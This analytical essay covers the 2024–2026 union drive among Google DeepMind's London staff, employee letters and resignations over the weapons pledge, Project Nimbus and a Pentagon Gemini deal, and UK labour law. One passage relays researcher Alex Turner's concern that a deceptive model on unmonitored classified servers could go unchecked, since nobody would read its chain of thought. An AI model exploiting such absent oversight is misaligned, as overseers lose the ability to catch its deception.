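Weighing benefits against risks used to be an exception to one item on the list. Since February 2025 it has been the general test for Google's reviewers, and it covers weapons like any other use. Google also promised "appropriate human oversight", the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported, a phrase close to the wording on weapons in the Pentagon agreement 14 months later.

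The old list would probably not have stopped the Pentagon agreement. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and TIME noted in 2024 that the principles did not rule out selling AI to military clients. Critics could have argued that the word "implementation" covered a targeting system built around Gemini, because that system's purpose would be to help injure people. But Google could have replied that it supplied only the general model.

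The surveillance item would have been more useful to opponents of the deal. It referred to international norms, whereas the "any lawful use" clause depends on American law. An employee could have argued that analysing Americans' data bought from brokers broke those norms even though it was legal. But the list did not define the norms, and Google had warned on the same page that the list "may evolve".

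Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, which Hassabis wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as widespread as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for using it safely. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should win it. They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

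The argument about general-purpose technology has some merit, because the same model can summarise a hospital's records or an artillery unit's. But the old wording already allowed for this by referring to a technology's principal purpose. Hassabis and Manyika did not claim that any of the common frameworks prohibited what the old list had prohibited.

The remaining reason, national security, is the only one that bears directly on weapons. Someone who believes democracies need the best AI to deter their enemies could reasonably think the 2018 list was too strict. But Google did not openly make that argument. Its announcement never mentions weapons or the removal of the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that when Bloomberg asked about the change, a spokesperson simply shared the announcement.

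Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". In April 2026 the company stressed that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models. Staff who had read the announcement closely could have foreseen such a contract.

### Project Nimbus and the war in Gaza

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which they rent computing power, storage and AI tools to the Israeli government. TIME reported in April 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Defense was one of the customers and had its own agreement with Google under the contract. Israel was by then at war in Gaza, where more than 70,000 people had died by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly.

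Google responded that Nimbus covers ordinary work that Israeli ministries run on its commercial cloud. A spokesperson told TIME that the work was not "directed at" classified tasks or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. The ministries also had to accept Google's usage policy, which forbids using its products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury".

Google's statement describes the contract's purpose and rules, but not what the ministries do. Several Google workers told TIME that for privacy reasons the company sees little of how governments use its systems, so it might not be able to tell whether a customer was breaking the policy. A DeepMind employee called the statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

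*Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026), an article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, mentions another reported term, Israel's demand that both companies secretly warn it whenever they had to hand Israeli data to a court. The term would concern secrecy rather than AI in war. But if the report is right, Israel asked for treatment ordinary cloud customers do not get, and Google's description of Nimbus as a standard commercial service would be incomplete.

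The evidence that Israel's military had access to Google's AI is much stronger than the evidence that it used that AI to choose targets. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited reports that Israeli forces had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. It was unclear whether they had bought the technology or built it themselves, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025), which summarises the Financial Times report. Staff inferred the link to Google's AI, and an engineer involved in the union drive told the Financial Times that they were "putting two and two together".

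A year later some employees were more certain. "Our technology helped the IDF," one told the Guardian, referring to the Israeli military. A software developer interviewed for The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said more cautiously that Israel could use the models to analyse drone footage of Gaza. Neither is quoted naming a particular operation.

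DeepMind's leaders had repeatedly told staff that Israel used their work only for "administrative purposes", according to an employee quoted in Computer Weekly. The employee replied that even administrative use made what they called a genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Israel rejects the charge of genocide. The employee's argument doesn't depend on proof that Gemini picked a target, but it implies that a company selling payroll software to Israel's army would also be complicit. Many people would find that too broad. Others would accept it because they think nobody should sell anything to an army committing crimes on that scale.

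### From a letter to a union

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff worldwide, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking it to end its military contracts. They did not name any particular military and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to TIME's report on the Israeli defence ministry and to articles alleging that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and choosing targets in Gaza. They may have left out the name to win signatures from colleagues who disagreed about the war, or because they objected to all military work.

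The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new body to prevent military use of the technology. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms bound its cloud customers, according to notes seen by TIME. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the requests, four people told TIME.

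Both sides had appealed to Google's existing commitments. The signatories argued that military contracts violated the AI principles, and Ibrahim's assurance closely matched the principles' list of forbidden applications. Eight months after she gave it, Google deleted the list. Staff could no longer accuse the company of breaking its own published rule on weapons, and they had learned that managers could withdraw such a rule at will. That gave them a reason to want an agreement that Google could not change on its own, which is what unions try to negotiate.

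Protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against Nimbus, as The National and Reuters reported. Google said at the time that they had disrupted colleagues' work. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that after that episode Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise. A union offered them a way to organise outside the company's control. When Unite collected signatures for its wider campaign among Google's UK staff, it promised not to give Google the names.

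By April 2025, roughly 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU. Three employees involved told the Financial Times that reports of Google's sales to the Israeli defence ministry had caused "disquiet", and according to The Jewish Chronicle's summary, staff were also unhappy about the lost pledge. "People feel duped," the engineer said. Five employees had recently resigned, citing the Israeli contract and the new AI policies. Google told the newspaper that it developed AI responsibly and encouraged "constructive and open dialogue" with employees, many of whom already belonged to staff groups, works councils and unions. The quoted reply did not address the contract or the pledge.

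### Older and newer motives

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) gave different reasons for the drive in two statements. On 5 May 2026 it said that DeepMind's workers were "seeking an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", in a statement quoted by Alliance News. Two weeks later, in a press release about talks with management, it traced the drive to Google's decision in 2025 to abandon its commitments on weapons and surveillance, and did not mention Israel or the United States. The union may have thought a broken company promise was easier to raise with managers than two wars, but it has not explained the difference.

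Steinhorn interviewed two anonymous union supporters for an article published on 1 December. One was the member who had joined over authoritarian governments, including the American one. Steinhorn wrote that much of the impetus for the drive had come from Israel's use of DeepMind's technology against the people of Gaza. The developer quoted in The National also mentioned Gaza first, then added that there had "also been a deal" with the Trump administration's Department of War.

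Gaza has the longest record as a motive. It appears in the links of the 2024 letter, in the reports of April 2025 and in interviews from May and December 2026, whereas the war with Iran and the Anthropic dispute appear only in 2026 and in far fewer interviews. This record doesn't measure how many members cared about each issue, because journalists chose which remarks to print. Middle East Eye and The National, for example, write largely for readers interested in the Middle East.

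The dropped weapons pledge and the contract with Israel are separate grievances, though the same people often raised both. Google signed the contract, Nimbus, in 2021 and kept it for more than three years while the pledge was in force, so it evidently saw no conflict between them. Restoring the pledge, as the union demanded in 2026, would not by itself end the contract. It might satisfy members who joined because the pledge was dropped, but probably not those who joined over Gaza.

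The older grievances, the unanswered letter and the deleted pledge, also strengthen a weak point in the Guardian worker's argument by giving employees reasons to doubt Google's managers. The Iran war and the Anthropic dispute are reasons to distrust the Pentagon, but someone could distrust the Pentagon and still expect the managers to deal with it carefully. By April 2026, a DeepMind employee could point to two years in which ordinary requests had achieved very little, which is a better argument for a union than anything the Pentagon did.

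### What the three reasons added

The clearest change in 2026 was in the union's target. Reports from April 2025 describe a campaign against Google's links with Israel and its removal of the weapons pledge. A year later, the CWU named the American military as well as Israel's. This objection was not entirely new, because the signatories of the 2024 letter had opposed all military customers when Google was already selling to the American armed forces. But no 2025 account of the union drive quotes an employee complaining about the Pentagon.

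Even employees who had accepted Google's defence of Nimbus could not apply it to the reported Pentagon deal. The company had told critics that its work for Israel involved no classified tasks and that its usage policy forbade violence. The Pentagon wanted Gemini for classified networks and for all lawful uses, which include attacking military targets.

It is harder to establish whether the news also made the members act sooner. They voted about 14 months after the drive began, around the time reports of the deal appeared. That timing fits the worker's account, but it would also fit a union that spent a year recruiting and called a vote when it felt strong enough. The two unions' earlier application to the Central Arbitration Committee shows they were seeking recognition at Google before any war with Iran. Minutes of the organisers' meetings would show when they decided to hold the DeepMind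 vote, but nobody has published any.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that many staff still did not know about the Pentagon deal, because Google had never clearly announced it internally. Union members were probably better informed than most, but the remark makes it less likely that the deal had changed opinion across the whole office by April.

The three reasons may also have brought in new members. The Communication Workers Union claimed on 20 May that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined "in previous months". It gave no figures and did not say which months. DeepMind has little history of union membership, so even a record number could be quite small.

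Monthly membership figures would test the claim, but none had appeared by early December 2026. Suppose the union had 300 members at DeepMind in spring 2025. If it had 310 at the end of January 2026 and 500 at the end of April, something in those three months probably drew people in. If it already had 490 in January, almost nobody would have joined for the three reasons, and the older grievances would explain most of the growth.

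Even monthly totals could not separate the effect of the war from that of the Anthropic dispute, because Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic and the first bombing of Iran were a day apart. Weekly figures might show a rise after The Information reported Google's negotiations on 16 April. The union would have to ask people why they joined to learn which event mattered to each of them, ideally on the day they joined. Members interviewed months later may give the reason that has been in the news most recently.

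The legal procedure for recognition is unlikely to show when or why members joined the union. According to Unite's petition page, the Central Arbitration Committee or Acas, the state conciliation service, can check a union's support confidentially, counting anyone who belongs to both unions only once. This would give a reliable total for a single date, which could show that the union had grown since 2025.

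## What other Google employees wrote and why some resigned

The worker quoted in the Guardian was anonymous and spoke only briefly. During 2026, other Google employees explained their objections at greater length in letters, essays and interviews, and several used their own names. Almost all objected to a Pentagon deal. Fewer mentioned Anthropic, and hardly any mentioned Iran.

### The February letter

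In late February, as Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", nearly the same uses that Anthropic had excluded.

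The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 28 February the totals were 573 and 93, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), which describes the signatories as confirmed current employees, though some are not named publicly. Fortune (2026) put the combined total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly a thousand.

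The letter could hardly have cited the Iran war, because it responded to the Pentagon's "current demands" before the deadline of 27 February, and the bombing began the next day. It also asked the companies to "continue to refuse", although Google had already agreed to lift its ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Perhaps the employees did not know this, or thought it tactful to treat their managers as allies.

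A separate petition went to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who organised it, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two. They asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the two red lines. Many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of people outside the United States, according to a footnote that the New York Times published. They had left this out of the request to improve its chances. Turner later regretted the omission because he decided that protection for Americans alone was too little to ask for.

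### The April letter to Sundar Pichai

In their 27 April letter to Google's chief executive, employees went further and asked the company to refuse all classified work, whatever the contract said about weapons or surveillance. They argued that Google's staff would be unable to find out about harmful uses on a classified network, or to stop them. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) quotes them as writing that their concern includes autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "but extends beyond" these. They also wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

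News organisations published different counts of the signatures:

- ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* gave more than 560.
- The Next Web gave more than 580, a figure it credited to Bloomberg.
- SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) gave about 600.
- AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gave more than 600, citing a statement issued that Monday.

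The figures probably differ because people kept signing and journalists received the total at different times. A count of more than 560 is also consistent with one of 605. Bloomberg attributed its information to the organisers, and no outlet described making its own count. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the total had reached around a thousand, which would mean that several hundred people signed after Google made the deal.

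The Next Web counted more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents among the signatories. SiliconANGLE reported that most signatories worked with Google's AI systems.

Google did not change course, and Walker defended its military work in his memo to staff the next day. The researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that Google's internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships never explicitly acknowledged the agreement, and said the deal felt as if Google had made it "in the dark". The researcher asked only that staff use "the little leverage that exists" to get a commitment to more transparency.

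### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner published his essay on 15 July 2026, after leaving Google. In January of that year, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner had learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration enforcement through other companies. He asked Google to stop. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he widened his campaign to include the classified deal that Google was negotiating.

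Turner had already decided that petitions, sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations would not sway Google. He thought the company would hardly notice losing 100 research engineers but would notice losing a few people it could not replace. He settled on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. The union organisers took the opposite approach, hoping that ordinary employees would gain influence by acting together. Turner worked in San Francisco, so he would have been outside their London bargaining unit in any case.

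Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. On 26 February Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel calling on the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and he privately invited them to sign the petition to Dean. He also recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the amicus brief for Anthropic. He urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's own name. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

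Turner had less success outside Google. At a Paris conference he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for campaigning against autonomous weapons, to make a statement. Russell told the audience that his association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. According to Turner, the poll never took place and no statement followed.

Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that they would accept one, citing Google's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. He was right, but that does not prove that the contracts or the antitrust cases were the reason. He acknowledges that his account of private conversations is one-sided, because he left out most of what the other people said.

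### His proposed red lines

Turner used vacation days in March to write a 25-page "Framework" for contracts with government bodies that use force or coercion. It had two main standards. Systems using Google's AI could not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and customers could not use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals whom investigators had not already identified. The framework would still allow missile defence, logistics and the analysis of known suspects.

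If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would demand the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and would decline any use that failed its own standards. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance on weapons. Inside Google, a seven-person review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Pichai could overrule it, but the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees.

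Under these terms, an analyst could still ask Gemini to rank forty possible targets, as long as a person properly controlled each strike. "Appropriate" would be as vague as it is in Google's actual contract, but an outside auditor could ask whether an officer who approved forty strikes in two minutes had controlled any of them. Google's reported terms leave that judgement to the Pentagon. The second standard would also stop an agency from buying Americans' location records and using Gemini to search them for likely protesters, even if both steps were legal.

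The plan's weak point was that it depended on one office. Turner designed it so that he had to trust only the chief scientist, Dean, and only for long enough to appoint the review body. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead that body, but Dean did not take up the idea. In August Dean left Google to found a start-up, so even if Google had adopted the plan in the spring, someone else would have been filling vacancies on the review body within months.

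Turner sent the Framework directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the Pentagon deal on 27 April. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat.

### Would the Pentagon have refused?

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the Framework and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless, but he says Google could then have walked away. He also thinks that if Google had shown more independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a second large company's refusal would have made the rest of the industry less timid.

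The coalition is the weaker part of Turner's answer, because OpenAI signed its contract about two weeks before he drafted his proposal. His point about a second refusal is more convincing, because Google would have been harder to punish than Anthropic. But nobody knows whether officials would have backed down or found another way to punish Google. Turner's critics could fairly reply that he was asking the company to take that risk over a contract that others would fill.

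If the Pentagon was bound to say no, the Framework's practical use was to help Google defend its own refusal. Google could have told the public which military uses it was willing to support and left the Pentagon to explain why they were not enough. This would also have answered Hassabis's argument that democracies need help from AI companies, since Turner's terms would have allowed most of the work he described.

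### Why Turner left

Turner had thought about leaving since February, when he concluded that Google would probably sign. He believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed, but after the deal he "just couldn't do any more work". He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

Turner also had a safety objection that the letters barely mentioned. Developers can look for deception by reading a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. He expected the Pentagon to run Gemini on isolated servers where, by default, nobody with the right training would read that text. A deceptive model would then have access to powerful people and little supervision. He was guessing about the servers, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*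 (2026) lends the guess some support. Google Cloud had announced in May 2025 that the Pentagon could use its isolated hardware for secret work and that Gemini was available at that level.

He mentioned Iran only briefly in the essay, in a remark about Claude's unknown role in the bombing of the school at Minab. To argue against the Pentagon's idea of "lawful", he relied mainly on its attacks on boats off Venezuela. By late February these attacks had killed more than 150 people, and he thought most of them were probably innocent fishermen. Legal experts had identified possible war crimes, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors, while the Pentagon maintained that the attacks were legal.

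The boat strikes are more useful evidence for judging an "any lawful use" clause than the decision to attack Iran, because they concern how the Pentagon interprets the law when it kills people rather than why a president starts a war. They were also public well before the union vote, so the worker in the Guardian's article could have cited them.

### Trust and governance

Hassabis has defended staying inside Google and working with its leaders. After failing to win a separate legal structure for DeepMind, he told his biographer that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years in advance would probably draw lines in the wrong places. He preferred to earn the trust of Google's executives, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question arose.

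Turner replied that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to lose. He pointed to the agreement, which contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, as Turner acknowledges, and Google's withdrawal from the drone contest shows that internal review could sometimes stop a project. But employees can't tell whether an executive has any influence if there is no public evidence of it.

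Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*, according to Turner. Kirsch argued that limits must bind both the laboratories and the state, and made a case for the union. Events in 2025 and 2026 fit both parts of his argument. Google deleted its weapons pledge, which nothing outside the company required it to keep. Anthropic kept its limits, and the government used its power over contractors to punish it. A union might help bind the laboratories by giving employees a voice that managers do not control, but it could do little to bind the state without help from legislators or courts.

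Kirsch resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings, EconoTimes reported. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Turner's experience suggests that an employee can take a concern to the top of the company through those channels and still not get a decision. Google also did not explain in its response how it can apply a usage policy on a network where it cannot see how its AI is used.

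### Sofia Liguori and the other departures

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on AI to help electricity grids waste less power. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she says she now thinks of this work as "building the nice face of the devil". Her objections began with Gaza. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly aware of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and she wrote to her team about it when she returned in August 2025.

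Liguori asked how the team could do "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put the subject on a meeting agenda. She then shared news articles in internal channels where, by her account, posts containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against "aggressive language". She also signed the April letter to Pichai.

The Pentagon deal finally led her to leave. She stopped working the day after it became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she objected to Google's military contracts with both the United States and Israel. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". Her concerns also went beyond military work, and she wrote that deploying AI agents in a race between companies would "definitely be a net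 evil". That belief would be a reason to leave DeepMind even if Google cancelled its contracts with both countries.

René Mayrhofer, a director outside DeepMind responsible for Android platform security, had announced earlier, in June, that he was leaving because of the deal. He wrote that management had "lost its moral compass" and called his decision "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. In July Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. By October the BBC was reporting that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but it gave no total.

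Dean's exit is harder to classify. Turner welcomed it as consistent with the 2018 pledge but admitted that no public information connected it to the Pentagon. Dean said he was attracted to starting a company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some DeepMind employees saw Dean's exit and Hassabis's move to chairman as a further loss for a once-independent laboratory. Turner had tried to reach Pichai through both men, and by late summer neither route was open to anyone else.

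More people may have left in protest than is publicly known, because anyone who left before early November had a reason to stay quiet. Breese reported that Google employees sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, and Liguori feared a lawsuit when she spoke out. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that agreement against people who criticised it after leaving.

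### Which of the three reasons they cited

A second DeepMind worker told the Guardian that many colleagues had struggled with what they saw as their complicity in Israel's war in Gaza. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* quotes the passage.

| Statement in 2026 | Pentagon deal | Iran war | Anthropic dispute | Other main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February open letter | yes, as a demand | no | yes | none |
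| April letter to Pichai | yes | not in published extracts | not in published extracts | secrecy of classified work |
| Second Guardian worker, May | not quoted | not quoted | not quoted | Gaza |
| Mayrhofer, June | yes | not quoted | not quoted | Google's ethics |
| Turner, July | yes | in passing | yes | immigration enforcement, boat strikes |
| Kirsch, 2026 | yes | not quoted | the later order to block new models | weak oversight at Google |
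| Liguori, October | yes | not quoted | not quoted | Gaza, AI's effect on society |

The war's near absence from the April letter is surprising because employees wrote the letter eight weeks after the bombing began. The omission doesn't show that they were indifferent, since people who organise an open letter want as many signatures as possible, and colleagues who supported the war would not have signed a letter condemning it. For a similar reason, the petitioners who wrote to Dean had already dropped a demand that many of them believed in. Interviews and resignation letters are better evidence of what employees thought about the war because each person needed no one else's agreement, but Iran is a minor theme in those too.

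The employees who signed, spoke out or resigned are a poor sample of the London staff who could vote on a union, because they chose to act and most of their colleagues did not. Many of the signatories worked in the United States, where domestic surveillance and immigration raids affected them directly, and no published count separates London signatories from those in other offices. Of the four people who resigned and gave their names, published accounts place only Liguori in London.

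### Employees who accepted military work

No engineer or researcher quoted in these letters, essays and interviews favoured the Pentagon deal or opposed the union. Many employees may well have done so, but those who agreed with Pichai had no reason to petition him, and those who doubted the union could decline to join. Others had never heard of the deal or were worried about their jobs. The public arguments for military work have come from executives such as Hassabis and Walker, whose positions required them to defend it.

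The critics also disagreed among themselves. Turner told Google's leaders that he had "no problem" with the company working for lawful administrations of either party. He thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none. He would therefore have accepted a good deal of work that the CWU's stated aim, ending the US military's use of Google's AI, would rule out.

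A reader commenting on Turner's essay on the forum LessWrong argued that Google might do more good by signing the deal and then quietly failing to cooperate, because open defiance would cost the company money and expose its most principled people to reprisals. Turner answered that Google had promised to adjust its safety settings and had given up any veto, which left little room for quiet resistance. He also could not name an executive who would want to try it.

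## What the unions demanded and what Google would negotiate

Turner tried to change Google's policy by persuading a few senior people. The union organisers want a negotiated agreement that managers could not later withdraw on their own. Distrust of the Pentagon is a good reason to join a union only if the union has some chance of getting such an agreement. Its chances depend on what the staff asked for, what British law would make Google discuss, and how much pressure staff could put on Google to go beyond what the law requires.

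### The demands

In May 2026 the CWU said its members wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries. Nolan reported that the staff wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork added a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

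By autumn some researchers were also campaigning for the freedom to criticise Google after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that the company had removed a lifetime ban on criticism from new hires' contracts, and that the researchers wanted it removed from older contracts too.

| Demand | Google's Pentagon deal | Iran war | Anthropic dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| End US and Israeli military use | Would end the deal | Would keep Google's AI out of the war | Might expose Google to similar penalties |
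| Restore the weapons pledge | Might limit targeting and surveillance, depending on how Google read it | Might limit use in targeting | No effect |
| Independent ethics body | Would help if it could block contracts | Would help only if it could reject the customer | No effect |
| Right to refuse work | Would protect the employee but leave the deal in place | Same | No effect |
| Assurances over automation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
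| Freedom to criticise Google | Would let former staff argue against the deal in public | Little effect | No effect |

None of the demands would resolve the Anthropic dispute, because an agreement between Google and its staff cannot determine how the Pentagon treats suppliers. Meeting the most ambitious demand would put Google in roughly the position Anthropic was in, and a British union could do nothing to protect the company.

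The right to refuse work is the most modest of the military demands, but it is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. The ZNetwork writer conceded that models generalise well beyond what their makers trained them for, so engineers can contribute to military AI without intending to. An engineer who never joins a military project but makes Gemini better at reading long documents still helps a military analyst who gives it reports on forty possible targets. To avoid contributing, that engineer would have to stop working on Gemini.

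The right of refusal would matter more to anyone asked to do something specifically for the Pentagon. One source reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If so, an employee with this right could decline to make the adjustments. Google could then ask a colleague, so the right would obstruct the work only if many people with the necessary skills used it.

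### What recognition would oblige Google to discuss

Google DeepMind refused voluntary recognition in May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines what an employer must negotiate after compulsory recognition in almost the same words. Unite's earlier petition at Google UK covered the same subjects.

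Military contracts and all the demands in the table fall outside that definition. If the Central Arbitration Committee ordered recognition and the two sides could not agree how to bargain, the committee would impose a procedure that a court could enforce. Google would then have to meet the unions and discuss a claim for higher pay or longer holidays, but would not have to accept it. Its managers could lawfully decline to discuss the Pentagon deal.

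According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that staff can negotiate only over matters of this kind and not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law compels Google to negotiate only over these matters, but an employer and a union may agree to bargain over anything else, so Google could choose to negotiate a right of refusal or an ethics body.

Even a narrow right to bargain could be useful. A union that negotiates pay meets managers regularly and can offer concessions. DeepMind's researchers are well paid, so they might accept a smaller rise in return for a clause letting them refuse work on moral grounds. Nothing suggests that the unions have planned such an offer, and members who joined over pay might object to it.

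Recognition also gives a union some rights on matters beyond pay, hours and holidays. An employer planning to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must consult the recognised union. Recognition would therefore give the demand about automation some legal support, although that demand is unrelated to the worker's reasons for distrusting the Pentagon.

Employees who expose wrongdoing have some protection without a union. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which must concern something such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. The law sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling the employer or a regulator, and it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for instance under official secrets law. The law would give little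 help to someone who revealed a use of Gemini that was lawful but, in their view, immoral, and under an "any lawful use" clause those may be the uses that trouble employees most.

### Striking over a customer

The CWU told Nolan that its campaign would include in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. By early December no outlet had reported a research strike. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close.

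A union can call a strike without being recognised, but it needs a "trade dispute". Section 244 of the 1992 Act defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects. These include terms and conditions of employment, dismissals, discipline, and how an employer divides work among its staff, but not the employer's choice of customers. If a union calls a strike outside this definition, the employer can ask a court to stop it and can sue the union for its losses.

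The closest precedent is BBC v Hearn (1977), in which a broadcasting union protesting against apartheid threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the union was objecting to the audience rather than to its members' working conditions. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the court might have decided differently if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

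DeepMind's staff are asking for something close to that term. A strike for the right to refuse military work would have a much better chance in court than a strike to cancel the Pentagon deal, because it would concern their conditions of employment. A strike in support of a colleague Google dismissed for refusing such work would be even safer, because dismissal is on the statutory list.

But later law makes Lord Denning's suggestion less reliable. In an April 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross warned that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into employment contracts. Later that year Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute, which had covered any dispute "connected with" the listed subjects. Google's lawyers could quote the CWU's statement of 5 May, which said that the workers were "seeking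 an end to" American and Israeli military use. The unions would have to show that they mainly wanted the right of refusal itself, and were not using it as a legal device to end the military contracts.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made lawful strikes easier to organise. Since February 2026, unions have had to give employers ten days' notice of a strike instead of fourteen, and a successful ballot authorises action for twelve months instead of six. Employees on a lawful official strike are also specially protected against dismissal for as long as the strike lasts, whereas this protection usually ended after twelve weeks before. The Act did not add customers or ethics to the list of subjects over which workers can lawfully strike.

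These rights cover only action that a union has properly organised. If a group of union members agreed among themselves to stop improving Gemini, Google could treat this as a breach of contract and stop their pay. It could also dismiss them, and in most cases they could not claim unfair dismissal. Staff who joined a "research strike" could therefore be well protected or at risk of losing their jobs, depending on the strike's stated purpose and on whether the union had balloted for it.

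### Have DeepMind's staff lost their leverage?

Employees have sometimes changed Google's policy without any legal right to negotiate it. In 2018 their opposition to Project Maven, which included a petition, led Google to give it up. A similar petition failed in 2026, and Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* presents the union drive as a response to that failure.

Former and current staff gave Nolan several explanations for the difference. One former employee, who resigned over Maven, said technology companies now want to move money from staff to AI and think AI may even replace engineers. The former employee also said that workers in the industry had never organised well because their employers treated them well and they saw little need. A DeepMind researcher thought automation was making protest harder by reducing the number of people companies employ.

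Nolan also pointed out that Google can now say its rivals have signed similar contracts and that refusing would have carried serious legal and business risks. Since the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, staff who want Google to refuse a contract have to make accepting it more troublesome than the possible penalties for refusing. A union might help them do that, but it cannot reduce the penalties.

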